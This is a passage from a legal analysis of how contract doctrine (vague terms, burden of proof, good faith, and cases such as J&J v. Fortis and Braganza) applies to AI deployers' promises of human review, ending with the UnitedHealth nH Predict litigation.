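Deployers that make one promise to thousands of customers can't easily use the cost of drafting to justify vague wording, because they can spread that cost across all their contracts. Suppose a hospital and its software supplier could spend $60,000 defining proper review for every type of case. Writing "meaningful review" instead would cost almost nothing, but it would carry a 5% chance of a lawsuit that costs $400,000 more to argue. That risk costs $20,000 on average, so the vague wording is cheaper for a single contract. But if the supplier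 offers the same contract to 200 hospitals, the precise wording costs only $300 per hospital.

The choice also depends on whether the parties or the judge will know more. The parties know their own business better than a judge will, but the judge will know what happened after they signed. In *Eastern Air Lines v. Gulf Oil*, the parties had tied the price of jet fuel to a published price for one kind of crude oil. After the oil crisis of the 1970s, the published price no longer tracked the market because of government regulation, and the court declined to choose a substitute. Scott and Triantis suggest that the parties could have avoided this by adding "any other appropriate index" to the contract. A promise to spend ten minutes on each file could fail in a similar way if patients' records became much longer.

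Many contracts combine specific and vague terms. A lender can typically demand early repayment if the borrower misses an instalment or lets its insurance lapse, and also if the lender believes in good faith that repayment is in doubt. The vague term covers events the list missed, and a court can use the list to see what sort of event the parties had in mind. But a list can narrow a promise too far. In one case, a lease allowed the landlord to evict "for good cause" and gave examples such as unpaid rent and serious damage. The court held that keeping a dog, though it broke the lease, was not good cause. Drafters who don't want the examples to limit the term usually write "including but not limited to".

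A court does not have to be right every time for a promise to work. In an example from Scott and Triantis, a seller can save $200 by using an ordinary veneer instead of the premium one it promised, and it owes $400 if a court finds that it did. By the time of the trial the veneer is worn, so the court makes mistakes. Suppose it holds the seller liable 75% of the time if the veneer was ordinary and 20% of the time if it was premium. Cheating then costs the seller an average of $300 in damages and honesty costs $80. The difference of $220 is more than the $200 it would save, so the seller keeps its promise. In general it will do so when

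(q − p) × D > c

where *q* is the chance of liability after breaking the promise, *p* the chance after keeping it, *D* the damages and *c* the cost of keeping it.

If the only evidence is a signature that appears on every file, careful and careless reviewers look the same. Then *q* and *p* are nearly equal, and even enormous damages do little to improve the reviews. To make a believable promise, a deployer needs evidence that would look different if it had broken the promise.

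### What would prove "meaningful human review"?

A court that had to apply those words would probably hear about some of the following proxies. None of them settles the question alone.

| Proxy | What it proves | How a deployer could satisfy it emptily |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's licence | The reviewer had the training to judge such cases | Have a licensed physician sign denials in bulk, or in a specialty she doesn't practise |
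| Minutes spent | The reviewer had time to read the file | Leave files open on the screen while she does other work |
| Documents opened | The reviewer could see more than the software's summary | Have her click through every document without reading |
| Share of decisions changed | The reviewer has the power to overrule the software and uses it | Reverse a quota of cheap claims and leave the expensive ones alone |

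The first three are much better evidence of a bad review than of a good one. A physician who spent eight seconds on a 200-page file did not read it, but one who spent twenty minutes may or may not have read it. If she never opened the hospital record, she ignored it, but opening it doesn't show that she took it into account.

The share of decisions changed is harder to interpret. A reviewer who never disagrees may be rubber-stamping, or the software may be very accurate. A reviewer who changes many decisions can be adding errors. The reviewer in the earlier example changes 5.35% of all decisions, but more than half of her changes are new mistakes, so the error rate ends up slightly higher than the software's own. The share is useful only when someone also checks a sample of the cases to see who was right.

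### Why leave the choice to a court?

If a commitment names a single proxy, the deployer knows exactly what to fake. Even an honest deployer has reason to concentrate on that proxy, which is the problem Holmström and Milgrom described. Scott and Triantis give the example of baseball, where a player's bonus is more likely to depend on an overall judgement, such as selection for the All-Star team, than on a count of home runs. A vague term can have a similar effect, because the promisor doesn't know which part of its performance a court will examine.

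Triantis applies the same idea to evidence. A party who knows which fact will decide a future case can create helpful records or destroy harmful ones early. If the court might choose among several facts, preparing evidence on any one of them is worth less.

Suppose an insurer would owe $100,000 for breaking its promise, proper review costs $30,000, and faking any one of the four proxies costs $10,000. If the contract names minutes spent as the only test, faking the minutes is the insurer's cheapest option. If the contract instead promises meaningful review and a court is equally likely to choose any of the four proxies, faking the minutes alone leaves a 75% chance of owing $100,000. Faking all four costs $40,000, so doing the reviews is cheaper.

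This works only if each proxy takes separate effort to fake. A deployer that controls its own database might use one short program to invent both the minutes and the opened documents. The court would then need evidence from another source, such as former reviewers or the hospital that sent the records.

Because litigation is expensive, it can also separate true claims from false ones. In an example from Triantis, a seller agrees to deliver a widget for $10 unless its costs reach $14. Delivering loses the seller $2 if its costs are $12, and $4 if they are $14. If it takes $3 worth of evidence to convince a court that costs are $14, whether or not the claim is true, only a seller whose costs really are $14 will present that evidence.

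Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, use this kind of reasoning to explain why most "material adverse change" clauses in company takeovers are vague. These clauses let the buyer withdraw if the target company's business seriously worsens between the agreement and the sale, which can be months apart. The parties could easily define such a change as a certain fall in revenue or share price. Lawyers urged them to do so after the attacks of September 2001 and again after the financial crisis, but most clauses stayed vague.

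Choi and Triantis point out that the seller usually knows the state of its business better than the buyer or a court does. When a buyer withdraws, the seller must decide whether to pay for a lawsuit. Suppose $100 million is at stake, and the seller has an 80% chance of winning if its business is sound but a 20% chance if it is failing. If the lawsuit costs the seller $40 million, only a seller with a sound business will sue. If it costs $10 million, both kinds of seller will sue, and if it costs $90 million, neither will. The benefit of vagueness therefore depends on the ratio of the litigation cost to the stakes.

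The argument shows that vague clauses can be the better choice, but it doesn't prove that this is why companies use them. Choi and Triantis discuss other possible reasons. Bankers who earn their fee when the parties sign have little interest in delaying a deal over a dispute that may never happen, and a party that asks for precise wording may seem to expect trouble.

### When the outsider is poor and the deployer has the records

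Most of this theory concerns companies with comparable lawyers and large sums at stake. A patient will not sue over a lost $8,000 treatment if the lawsuit would cost her $50,000, however strong her case. Patients can sometimes share the cost by suing as a group, but even a cheap lawsuit would not sort claims the way Choi and Triantis describe. The seller in their example knows the state of its own business, but the patient does not know how carefully anyone read her file, so a court can infer very little from her decision to sue.

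The calculation in which the insurer preferred real reviews to faking four proxies assumed that a lawsuit was certain. If the chance of a lawsuit is one in five, breaking the promise costs $20,000 on average, which is less than the $30,000 cost of the reviews. The insurer's cheapest option is then to skip proper reviews and fake nothing. A precise promise would help because it makes a breach cheaper to prove, which makes a lawsuit more likely.

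Vagueness also gives the deployer room to argue. According to Choi and Triantis, Schwartz and Scott object that parties exploit broad standards by offering whatever interpretation suits them. Scott and Triantis reply that both sides can propose proxies, and they see no general reason why the party that made the promise should win. That is less reassuring when only one side has the data. An insurer could tell the court that its physicians spend an average of twelve minutes per case. The patient might need the full log to show that her case got eight seconds. American courts can order the insurer to hand over the log in discovery, the pre-trial stage when each side can demand documents from the other, but she must already have sued, and she must pay someone to analyse it.

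Vague terms may become safer with use. *Optimally Vague Contracts and the Law* (Gennaioli and Ponzetto, 2017) presents a model in which each court decision establishes which proxies for performance count in later cases, so an uncertain phrase gradually acquires a known meaning. The model supports vague terms even when courts are very imperfect, because a judge can still use a new kind of evidence to catch bad performance. But parties who are bad at gathering evidence find such contracts too costly until enough precedents exist. An insurer's patients are in this position, and if their disputes settle or never reach a court, the precedents will not appear.

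### Who has to prove it

When neither side can prove its version, the side with the burden of proof loses. In a well-known American case, a buyer ordered "chicken", received low-grade fowl and sued. The buyer had the burden of proof, and it lost because the court could not tell whether the parties had meant only better birds. A patient who must prove that a review was not meaningful could lose in the same way.

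The person who sues over a broken contract normally has to prove the breach, even when the defendant has better access to the facts. Scott and Triantis show that a contract can shift this burden, most directly by stating who must prove what. Agreements that protect company directors against legal costs, for example, often presume that the director acted in good faith and require the company to prove otherwise. In the database that Scott and Triantis searched, 134 such agreements also set a higher standard of proof than the usual "more likely than not".

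The order of payment can also affect who has to prove what. A hospital that pays its supplier in advance must sue to get its money back, and so must prove that the reviews were poor. If it pays afterwards, the supplier may have to sue and prove that it did the work. Building contracts often make the final payment depend on a certificate from an architect, who knows the trade and wants to keep a reputation for fairness. Courts usually presume that the certificate is right unless someone shows fraud, bias or mistake. An independent clinician could certify a deployer's reviews in the same way.

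The burden of proof can also shift during a case. In *International Harvester v. Calvin*, a truck manufacturer had ended a dealer's contract over poor sales. The manufacturer only had to file a simple sworn statement to make the dealer prove that it had kept its side of the contract. But once the dealer produced evidence of a hidden motive, the manufacturer had to prove that it would have ended the contract anyway. A promise of human review could work similarly. A patient might need only a small piece of evidence, such as a missing record or an eight-second review, and the insurer would then have to prove that a real review took place.

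Moving the burden of proof to the promisor can backfire if proof is expensive. In another example from Scott and Triantis, it costs $100 to keep a promise and $105 to break it, so the promisor keeps it. If the promisor must also spend $10 to prove that it kept the promise, the total rises to $110, and breaking the promise becomes cheaper. Higher damages or cheaper proof would fix this. A deployer whose system automatically records each review can produce the evidence at little cost, so it is reasonable to ask the deployer for it.

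Scott and Triantis found no direct authority on whether courts will enforce clauses that move the burden of proof, though they expected courts to accept reasonable ones. A deployer that writes its own terms can also use these clauses to protect itself. An insurer, for example, could declare a signed form conclusive proof of meaningful review, leaving the patient with a vague promise and no way to show that the insurer had broken it.

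## What does the duty of good faith add to a declared process?

American courts read a duty of good faith into nearly every contract, which bars a party from using its discretion to defeat the contract's purpose. An insurer that promises "meaningful review" is therefore still bound by this duty when it decides for itself what counts as meaningful. The duty helps against a deployer that carries out a promised process only as a formality. It seldom adds a safeguard that the promise left out, and it doesn't protect an outsider who has no contract.

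### Honest and fair, but not necessarily skilful

The best-known statement of the duty is section 205 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American contract law. Under section 205, each party owes the other "a duty of good faith and fair dealing" when performing or enforcing the contract. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that states have enacted for sales of goods and some other transactions, contains a similar rule. *Good Faith Revisited* (Summers, 2009) explains that the Code's general definition of good faith used to require only honesty. It is now "honesty in fact and the observance of reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing", so a party can fail to meet it even if that party sincerely believes it behaved well.

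An official comment to the Code, reproduced in CALI's *Official Comments to Article 3*, treats unfair dealing and a lack of ordinary care as entirely different failures. A physician who studies a patient's file and misses an important scan may be negligent, but neither she nor the insurer has acted in bad faith. A patient has a better argument for bad faith if the insurer gives the physician eight seconds for each file, because the insurer chose to make proper review impossible.

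*Ten Questions About Good Faith and Fair Dealing* (Farnsworth, 2002) describes a dispute over a novel by the film actor Tony Curtis that illustrates the difference between honesty and skill. The publisher Doubleday had agreed to publish the book if it found the manuscript "satisfactory", but its editors thought the manuscript was junk and cancelled the contract. Curtis argued that good faith had obliged them to help him fix it. The court held that Doubleday had to judge the book honestly, and suggested that a publisher might break its duty by wilfully ignoring an author's request for comments. But it refused to require skilful editing. On similar reasoning, a patient could complain that the insurer's physicians ignored her records, but probably not that they read them poorly.

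She would also need a promise that the duty applies to. The Code's comments rule out a separate claim for bad faith, so a party must show that the other side failed to carry out a specific obligation in good faith. Some courts go further and require the breach of an express term. In *Good Faith and Reasonable Expectations*, Feinman describes a Burger King franchisee with two restaurants in Great Falls, Montana, who claimed that the company had acted in bad faith by authorising a competing one at an air base there. His claim failed because he could not point to an express term that Burger King had broken. Feinman objects that this makes the duty superfluous, since anyone who can prove the breach of an express term already has a claim.

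### Two accounts of bad faith

Scholars disagree about what the duty forbids. Summers argued in 1968 that "good faith" has no general meaning and serves only to exclude various kinds of bad faith. The Restatement largely follows his view. Its examples of bad faith include evading the spirit of the bargain, slacking off, deliberately performing badly and abusing a power to specify terms.

*Breach of Contract and the Common Law Duty to Perform* (Burton 1980) gives the main rival account. Anyone who signs a contract gives up some opportunities. On Burton's account, a party acts in bad faith if it uses its discretion to take back an opportunity that the other side reasonably expected it to have given up.

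Suppose an insurer promises physician review of 10,000 denials a year. A proper review takes ten minutes and costs $40 at a physician's rate of $240 an hour, so the insurer gives up $400,000 a year by making the promise. If it then counts an eight-second glance as a review, each one costs about 53 cents, and the insurer takes back nearly all of that money. Burton would call that bad faith. Summers would probably agree, since the insurer has evaded the spirit of the bargain.

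The two accounts could give different answers if the insurer pays for the full ten minutes but lets its physicians spend most of the time on other things. The insurer has saved nothing, so it is hard to say that it took back an opportunity, but it has tolerated slacking off, which is on the Restatement's list.

Burton thought that Summers's approach let courts impose obligations that the parties never agreed to. Summers replied that Burton's test was no more precise than his own in a new kind of case. Fagan (2020), in *Waiving Good Faith*, used software to look for language patterns in more than 20,000 good faith cases and found that courts mostly follow Summers. He acknowledges that judges may apply Burton's idea without using Burton's vocabulary, which this method would miss.

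Courts are also inconsistent about motive. Feinman describes a New Jersey landlord that kept putting off a tenant's questions until the tenant missed its chance to exercise an option. The state's highest court quoted definitions of good faith that include objective standards of fairness, but then called proof of a bad motive "vital". If a patient had to prove a bad motive, the log showing an eight-second review might not be enough. She might also need internal messages showing why the insurer allowed so little time.

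### When the deployer decides what is enough

Almost any promise of review leaves choices to the deployer, such as how long a review should take and which records the reviewer must read. Good faith helps most with these choices. Summers cites the Restatement's example of a worker who agrees to accept whatever pay the employer thinks reasonable in its "sole judgment". If the employer refuses to name any figure after the work is done, a court will set one.

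A party with discretion may still look after its own interests. Farnsworth describes a tenant who ran a car wash and paid rent based partly on its takings. The tenant stopped offering washes except as part of waxing and polishing, which raised profits but lowered takings and therefore the rent. The landlord lost his claim because the tenant had made a legitimate business judgment.

American Bakeries lost a case after using its discretion under a contract to escape it altogether. It had agreed to buy about 3,000 units for converting its vehicles to propane, "more or less depending on requirements". Within days it decided not to convert any vehicles and gave no reason. The court put the burden on the company to show good faith, and the company had not tried to. It needed at least a reason beyond second thoughts about the deal.

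A court could apply the same test to an insurer that cuts its review time from ten minutes to two. If new software now assembles the records that physicians used to search for, the insurer has a business reason consistent with its promise. If it cut the time only because reviews cost more than it had hoped, it is in much the same position as American Bakeries.

The closest precedent for an AI deployer's promise of human review is *Dalton v Educational Testing Serv* (1995), a New York Court of Appeals case about a college admission test. Brian Dalton, a student, took the test twice, and his score rose dramatically the second time. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the test, suspected that someone else had taken it for him and refused to release the score. Its contract with Dalton allowed him to submit evidence in reply. He did, but ETS made almost no effort to evaluate it. The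 majority held that ETS had broken the contract by failing to follow its own security procedures in good faith. A dissenting judge thought ETS had reserved enough discretion to do what it did.

The court ordered ETS only to consider Dalton's evidence in good faith. It did not order ETS to report the score to colleges, and it did not find the procedure itself unfair, as Education Week (1996) reported. Dalton's lawyer said he would return to a trial court to seek compensation for a lost scholarship and college places. A patient who proved that nobody had really reviewed her claim might similarly win a proper review, after which the insurer could refuse the claim again. Patients who have sued the insurer UnitedHealth over denials involving an algorithm have included a good faith claim.

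### A promise to try as hard as usual

Contracting parties who want more than good faith can add an efforts clause, which promises a stated standard of effort but not success. Farnsworth explains that this duty is more demanding because a party must advance the other side's interests, whereas good faith may require only that it not destroy them. Courts often measure effort against what similar businesses do. In one case, the court compared a brewer with the "average prudent comparable" brewer.

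A company can instead promise to match its own usual practice, as Johnson & Johnson (J&J) did when it bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, in 2019. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled unanimously on the resulting dispute in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* on 12 January 2026. It reached different results on an express promise about effort and on the implied duty of good faith.

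J&J and Auris disagreed about what Auris was worth because much of its value depended on products that regulators had not yet cleared. So J&J paid $3.4 billion upfront and agreed to an earnout, meaning further payments of up to $2.35 billion if the business met ten targets. Eight targets depended on FDA clearance and two on sales. Auris worried that J&J would neglect Auris's main surgical robot, iPlatform, because J&J was developing a rival called Verb.

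To reassure Auris, J&J promised "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach the regulatory targets. The contract defined these as efforts consistent with J&J's "usual practice" for "priority medical device products" of similar potential at a similar stage. J&J could consider ten factors, including safety, the difficulty of getting approval and expected profit. It could not act with the intention of avoiding an earnout payment or let the cost of those payments influence its decisions.

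Holmes, Halper and colleagues call this an "inward-facing" standard in *Delaware Supreme Court's Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract*. The contract did not define a priority device, but the only plausible comparison was J&J's orthopaedic robot, Velys. The courts could therefore ask whether J&J had treated iPlatform as it treated Velys.

### What J&J's own records proved

Within days of taking over Auris, J&J set up a contest between iPlatform and Verb called Project Manhattan. Over 25 days, eight surgeons tried seven difficult operations on both machines. More than 80 Auris employees stopped their planned work to get an early prototype ready, often with temporary fixes that created more work later. iPlatform won, but the trial judge held that the contest alone broke the efforts promise, because a company would not make a priority device's survival depend on a contest.

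J&J then combined the two programmes and moved more than 200 Verb employees onto the iPlatform team. Within a year, every engineer on iPlatform's original clinical engineering team had left. J&J also dropped Auris's plan to win clearance for a simple version first and add harder operations later, although it had used that approach for Velys. In 2020 it wrote the earnout down to zero, which produced an accounting gain of about $984 million, and stopped paying bonuses tied to the original targets. It cancelled iPlatform by the end of 2021 and never paid any of the earnout.

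J&J's internal documents made it difficult to describe many of these decisions as ordinary business judgments that went wrong. A September 2019 financial update showed that combining the robots would cause a one-year delay. When the chief executive asked why the combined project had a lower value than the two separate ones, the chief financial officer replied that it looked better "when you consider what will also happen with [the] contingent payment", meaning that J&J would save money by missing the targets. The chief executive approved the combination as a "good overall value case".

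On appeal, J&J did not challenge these findings of fact but argued that each of its decisions fitted at least one of the ten factors, such as profitability or competition from other products. The Supreme Court rejected this reading because it would have left the promise of priority treatment with no effect. The factors allowed J&J to choose among reasonable routes to the targets, but not to take steps that would predictably cause it to miss them.

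The sellers did not win every argument about effort. Another Auris robot, Monarch, missed a target after a patient died in a study of a device the robot needed. J&J spent time trying to persuade the FDA that no new trial was necessary, and failed. The courts held that J&J's effort was still commercially reasonable because it had been trying to reach the target and had only chosen a slow way to do so. A deployer with a similar clause could make honest mistakes in its reviews without breaking the promise.

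The internal records were decisive, but getting them was expensive. The parties produced more than 1.5 million documents and questioned witnesses under oath for 78 days before a ten-day trial. Sellers with more than a billion dollars at stake can pay for that, but few patients could, so an inward-facing promise would help patients only if they could get the comparison cheaply. An insurer might, for example, promise to spend as long on software-recommended denials as on its other denials, and publish the average time for each. The promise would be worth little if the insurer's usual reviews were also poor.

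### The safeguard that nobody wrote

The sellers lost on the first and largest iPlatform target. J&J would owe $400 million if the robot obtained "510(k) premarket notification" for two kinds of operation by the end of 2021. The 510(k) route is for devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A few months after J&J took over, the FDA announced that new surgical robots like iPlatform could no longer use this route. They would probably need "De Novo" review, which is for new kinds of device and usually takes longer.

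The trial judge used the implied duty of good faith to fill the gap. She found that the change would have made little difference, since J&J itself had projected a delay of about sixty days and the schedule had five months to spare. She therefore concluded that J&J had to pursue De Novo approval and treat it as equivalent.

The Supreme Court reversed this part of her decision. It held that the implied duty can fill a gap only when the parties could not have anticipated what happened. The FDA had told Auris in October 2018, four months before the contract, that the 510(k) route might be unavailable, and had publicly announced plans to change it. Both sides still thought 510(k) the most likely route, but the court asked only whether they could have foreseen a different outcome. They could have tied the payment to 510(k) clearance "or any successor or alternative pathway" but did not.

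The court relied partly on an older case about mobile phones. A partnership agreement had barred one partner from competing in "Cellular Service", a term that followed the federal licence categories of the time. Regulators later created a new kind of licence for a similar service. The court in that case refused to extend the ban to the similar service, although its licence category had not existed when the parties signed.

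The omission cost the sellers $300 million. The trial judge had valued each missed iPlatform target by multiplying its payment by the chance of success that the parties had expected. The first target came to 75% of $400 million, or $300 million. *Strategic Earnout Drafting Implications from Delaware Supreme Court in J&J/Auris* (Java, 2026) gives the same figure. The other five came to 80% of $750 million, or $600 million, which the sellers kept. Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the sellers, puts the final judgment at about $811 million, including damages for fraud.

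J&J still had to seek De Novo approval as a step towards the later targets, even though the contract never mentioned it. Once the FDA had approved a first version of iPlatform that way, later versions could use the 510(k) route, which those targets required. An express promise to work towards a goal can therefore require steps that the contract doesn't list, provided the goal is in the contract.

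### What this means for AI promises

A hospital's contract with a software supplier might require an outside team to test "version 4" of a diagnostic model. If the supplier replaces it with version 5, a Delaware court would be unlikely to extend the testing requirement to the new version, because buyers of AI software can foresee updates. An insurer's promise that a physician will review every "denial" could fail in the same way if its software began approving five days of care for patients who had asked for twenty.

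A supplier might also reserve the right to change its review procedure "at any time". In an earlier Delaware case, retired executives held shares that their company could buy back at book value "at any time". The company bought them back just before a sale that would have made them worth much more. The executives argued that this breached the duty of good faith, but they lost because they could have anticipated a sale when the company adopted its stock plan.

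The same court is more willing to apply the duty of good faith where a contract gives one party discretion over something central. It cites a 1948 case, *Blish v. Thompson Automatic Arms*, in which an underwriter could cancel a deal if market conditions made it inadvisable in the underwriter's "absolute judgment", but was still required to be honest and fair. Likewise, a supplier that had promised "appropriate" testing of every version could not decide that none was appropriate merely to save money. Drafters can therefore leave the method of a review somewhat open, but they should say which systems and decisions it covers.

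These rulings mainly concern experienced businesses with good lawyers and the chance to negotiate. A patient cannot bargain over the wording of her insurance policy, so it is less reasonable to say she should have asked for a better clause. Whether courts would treat her more generously may depend on the state. MacMahon (2015) notes that Texas recognises the duty only in special relationships, and Fagan lists California, Idaho and South Dakota as states that allow parties to waive it.

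### How England reviews a discretion

English law has no general duty of good faith in contracts. *The Basis of Contractual Duties of Good Faith* suggests that this may be a competitive advantage, since many businesses choose English law for its certainty. But English courts do examine how a party used the discretion a contract gave it, and their method suits process commitments well.

The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Braganza (Appellant) v BP Shipping Limited and another (Respondents)* (2015). Renford Braganza, the chief engineer on an oil tanker that BP managed, disappeared one night in May 2009 in the middle of the North Atlantic. His contract provided a death benefit unless the company was of the opinion that he had killed himself. BP's internal inquiry identified six factors that pointed to suicide, according to Dolby-Stevens (2015), in *Case Comment*. BP therefore refused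 to pay his widow.

Mrs Braganza won by three votes to two. The majority, led by Lady Hale, borrowed from the rules that courts use to review decisions by public bodies. Under those rules, a judge can ask whether the result was irrational and whether the decision-maker considered the right matters. BP had not considered the right matters. According to JHA's *Supreme Court sets standard of review of contractual decisions*, the court held that suicide is inherently improbable and that BP should have asked whether its evidence was strong enough to overcome that. The judges did not have to decide how Mr Braganza died.

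Lord Neuberger, who dissented, accepted that courts should review such decisions in this way but thought BP's evidence was sufficient. So judges can agree on the test but disagree about whether a particular review passed it.

Suppose an insurance policy covered any treatment unless, "in the insurer's opinion", it was unnecessary. Under *Braganza*, a patient could ask a court to examine what the reviewer considered. If the reviewer saw only the software's recommendation and never the hospital's records, the patient would have a strong argument without proving that she needed the treatment. A company buying software would be less certain to get such close scrutiny, because the employment relationship in *Braganza* influenced the majority's approach. American law is partly similar. Eisenberg (2018) writes in *Foundational Principles of Contract Law* that a party's honest belief in its own conduct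 is not enough, because objective tests also apply.

### Canada's duty not to mislead

Canada's Supreme Court has built a broader doctrine in three cases. In *Bhasin v. Hrynew* (2014), a company misled one of its dealers about its plans for his business and then declined to renew his contract, as it was entitled to do. The court held that parties must not lie to or knowingly mislead each other about matters directly linked to performing the contract. This duty applies to every contract, whatever the parties intended.

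*C.M. Callow Inc. v. Zollinger* (2020) extended the idea to half-truths and some silences. A group of condominium corporations had decided to end a contractor's winter maintenance contract but let him believe they would probably renew it. He did free work for them over the summer, hoping to please them. They could end the contract on ten days' notice, but they owed him damages for the deception.

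In *Wastech Services v. Greater Vancouver Sewerage and Drainage District* (2021), the court held that a party must use its discretion for the purposes for which the contract gave it. A public waste authority could decide how much rubbish went to each disposal site, and one year its choices cut a contractor's profits. The contractor lost the case because the authority had been trying to run the system efficiently, which was one of the purposes of that discretion.

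The duty of honesty could be especially useful for process commitments because applying it doesn't require deciding what makes a review good enough. Suppose a supplier stops using physicians but keeps sending a Canadian hospital reports that describe "our physician review". The hospital would need to show only that the supplier knew the reports were misleading, that the reports concerned the supplier's performance of the contract, and that they caused a loss.

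### No contract, no duty

None of these rules would help most people who read an AI company's public pledge. Farnsworth notes that American courts will not impose a duty of good faith unless there is a contract, and that the duty does not cover negotiations. A contract normally requires each side to give or promise something, and a company that publishes a safety framework usually asks nothing of its readers in return. A job applicant whom a program rejects has no contract with the employer or with the firm that built the program. People without a contract need other legal protections, such as consumer protection law.

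Paying customers are in a better position, but their contract may not include the pledge. Many written contracts have an integration clause, which makes the document the whole agreement and replaces earlier promises. A hospital might buy software because of the supplier's published testing policy, then find that the signed contract doesn't mention testing.

Auris's sellers received both kinds of promise. During the negotiations, J&J promised them a "light touch" in managing Auris and access to its "global candy store" of resources. The trial judge dismissed these statements as puffery, too vague to support a fraud claim. The sellers recovered about $61 million for a more specific statement. J&J's chief executive had called a $100 million target almost certain when J&J knew of the patient's death and an FDA investigation. They recovered about ten times as much, before interest, for the promise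 of priority treatment that Auris had insisted on including in the contract.

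## What happened when insurers promised that clinicians would decide?

Patients have sued three large American health insurers, UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna, alleging that they let software make decisions their plans reserved for clinicians. As of September 2026, no court had found that any of the three broke its promise. The early rulings suggest that a lawsuit can proceed on a statement about who decides even when its other claims fail, but that it is hard to determine what anyone lost if the insurer didn't follow that statement.

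### One sentence in the plan documents

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. It told members in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services you receive", according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). That sentence does not mention software, commit UnitedHealth to having a physician read every file, or explain what counts as making a decision.

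The case, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, is named for Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*. The plaintiffs say that nH Predict, a program built by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, made such decisions in place of physicians. The program compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how much care she will need after leaving hospital.

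The plaintiffs also say that employees had to follow the program's estimates or risk losing their jobs. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, cites internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of their projected length. For a projected 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. Clinicians had almost no room to disagree with the software if the target applied to each patient, and if it applied to the average, they could lengthen one patient's stay only by shortening another's.

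UnitedHealth denies that the program decided anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that nurses and therapists called care coordinators can approve care but cannot deny it. They pass doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians, known as medical directors, who review the patient's clinical information and decide. The memorandum calls nH Predict a "care support tool" for planning what a patient will need. The 2025 ruling recorded a broader denial, that UnitedHealth did not use nH Predict at all, so either the judge shortened the company's position or the company has since changed it.

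Both sides could be largely right about the facts. Suppose the software projects a stay of 17 days, a care coordinator plans the patient's discharge for that day, and the physician agrees after receiving a file with that date already in it. UnitedHealth could say that the physician decided, because she could have refused. If she would have risked discipline by refusing, the plaintiffs could call her review nominal, meaning that it was recorded but could not have changed the decision. The words "make decisions" do not settle which side is right, although the duty of good faith may help the plaintiffs if the physician's part was only a formality.

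The number of physicians doesn't settle the question either. If each of the 122 worked 1,800 hours a year and spent half an hour on each case, together they could review about 440,000 cases a year. But they may have had other duties, and a court would need to know how many cases they received.

The best-known number in the case, a "90% error rate" for nH Predict, is really the share of appealed denials that were overturned. The plaintiffs put that share at about 90%, but say only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 denials could be much better or just as bad, since patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, while the sickest may be unable to. A reversal also doesn't show who made the original decision, because a physician can wrongly refuse care without using software.

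### Why the contract claims survived

The plaintiffs began with seven claims, and UnitedHealth asked Judge John Tunheim to dismiss them all. A judge considering such a request assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so Tunheim's February 2025 ruling did not decide what UnitedHealth had done.

UnitedHealth first argued that the plaintiffs had not finished Medicare's four-level appeals process. The judge agreed that they normally had to, because their claims arose from denials of Medicare benefits, but he excused them. The plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that reached the late stages, which made it virtually impossible for anyone to finish. Some patients had gone without care in the meantime and become sicker or died.

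The second argument was preemption, meaning that federal law displaces state law. Under the Medicare Act, federal standards for Medicare Advantage plans override nearly all state law on the same subject. Those standards cover which services a plan must pay for and how it must reach its decisions. The judge therefore looked at what a court would have to decide to rule on each claim.

| Claim | What a court would have to decide | Result |
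|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Whether UnitedHealth did what its own documents described | Survived |
| Breach of the duty of good faith | The same | Survived |
| Unjust enrichment | Which medical payments UnitedHealth owed | Preempted |
| Insurance bad faith | Whether the denials, and the use of nH Predict, were reasonable | Preempted |
| Three claims under state statutes | Whether UnitedHealth used reasonable standards to evaluate claims | Preempted |

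Because UnitedHealth had said who would decide, the judge thought a court could apply "basic contract principles" and compare the company's conduct with its own documents. If UnitedHealth had promised only "reasonable coverage decisions", a court would have had to judge what was reasonable, and the claim would probably have failed along with the others. Process commitments therefore have a legal advantage that has little to do with how easy they are to prove.

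The advantage may shrink as the case goes on. If the evidence shows that physicians signed the denials but did little else, the court will have to determine how much review counts as a decision. Doing so comes close to judging how an insurer should decide, which federal standards already govern. UnitedHealth still lists preemption among its defences. The judge has also confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of terms in the plan documents, so the plaintiffs cannot use them to argue that relying on nH Predict was wrong in general.

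The plaintiffs' contract claims also depend on a sentence that UnitedHealth chose to write. If the company had never said who makes its decisions, they would have had nothing to compare its conduct with. Other insurers could respond to this ruling by deleting similar sentences from their documents or adding that clinicians decide "with the help of software". The federal standards would still apply to those insurers, but their members could no longer sue on this basis.

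### Records from before the software

In August 2025 UnitedHealth asked to begin with only the question of whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' own cases. It could then have tried to end the lawsuit based on a few files. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused because the plaintiffs were suing on behalf of a class of patients. On 9 March 2026 she ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of records (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026).

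| Subject | What UnitedHealth must produce | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Documents on how nH Predict works and what it was for, including whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians | Source code, data, rules and the medical guidelines behind it |
| Staff | Evaluation, pay and discipline records for those who recommend care after hospital | Discipline records for everyone else at naviHealth |
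| Money | Savings it expected on care after hospital, including from buying naviHealth | Its general revenue and profits |
| Oversight | Its AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, and government investigations of AI in these claims | Internal investigations |
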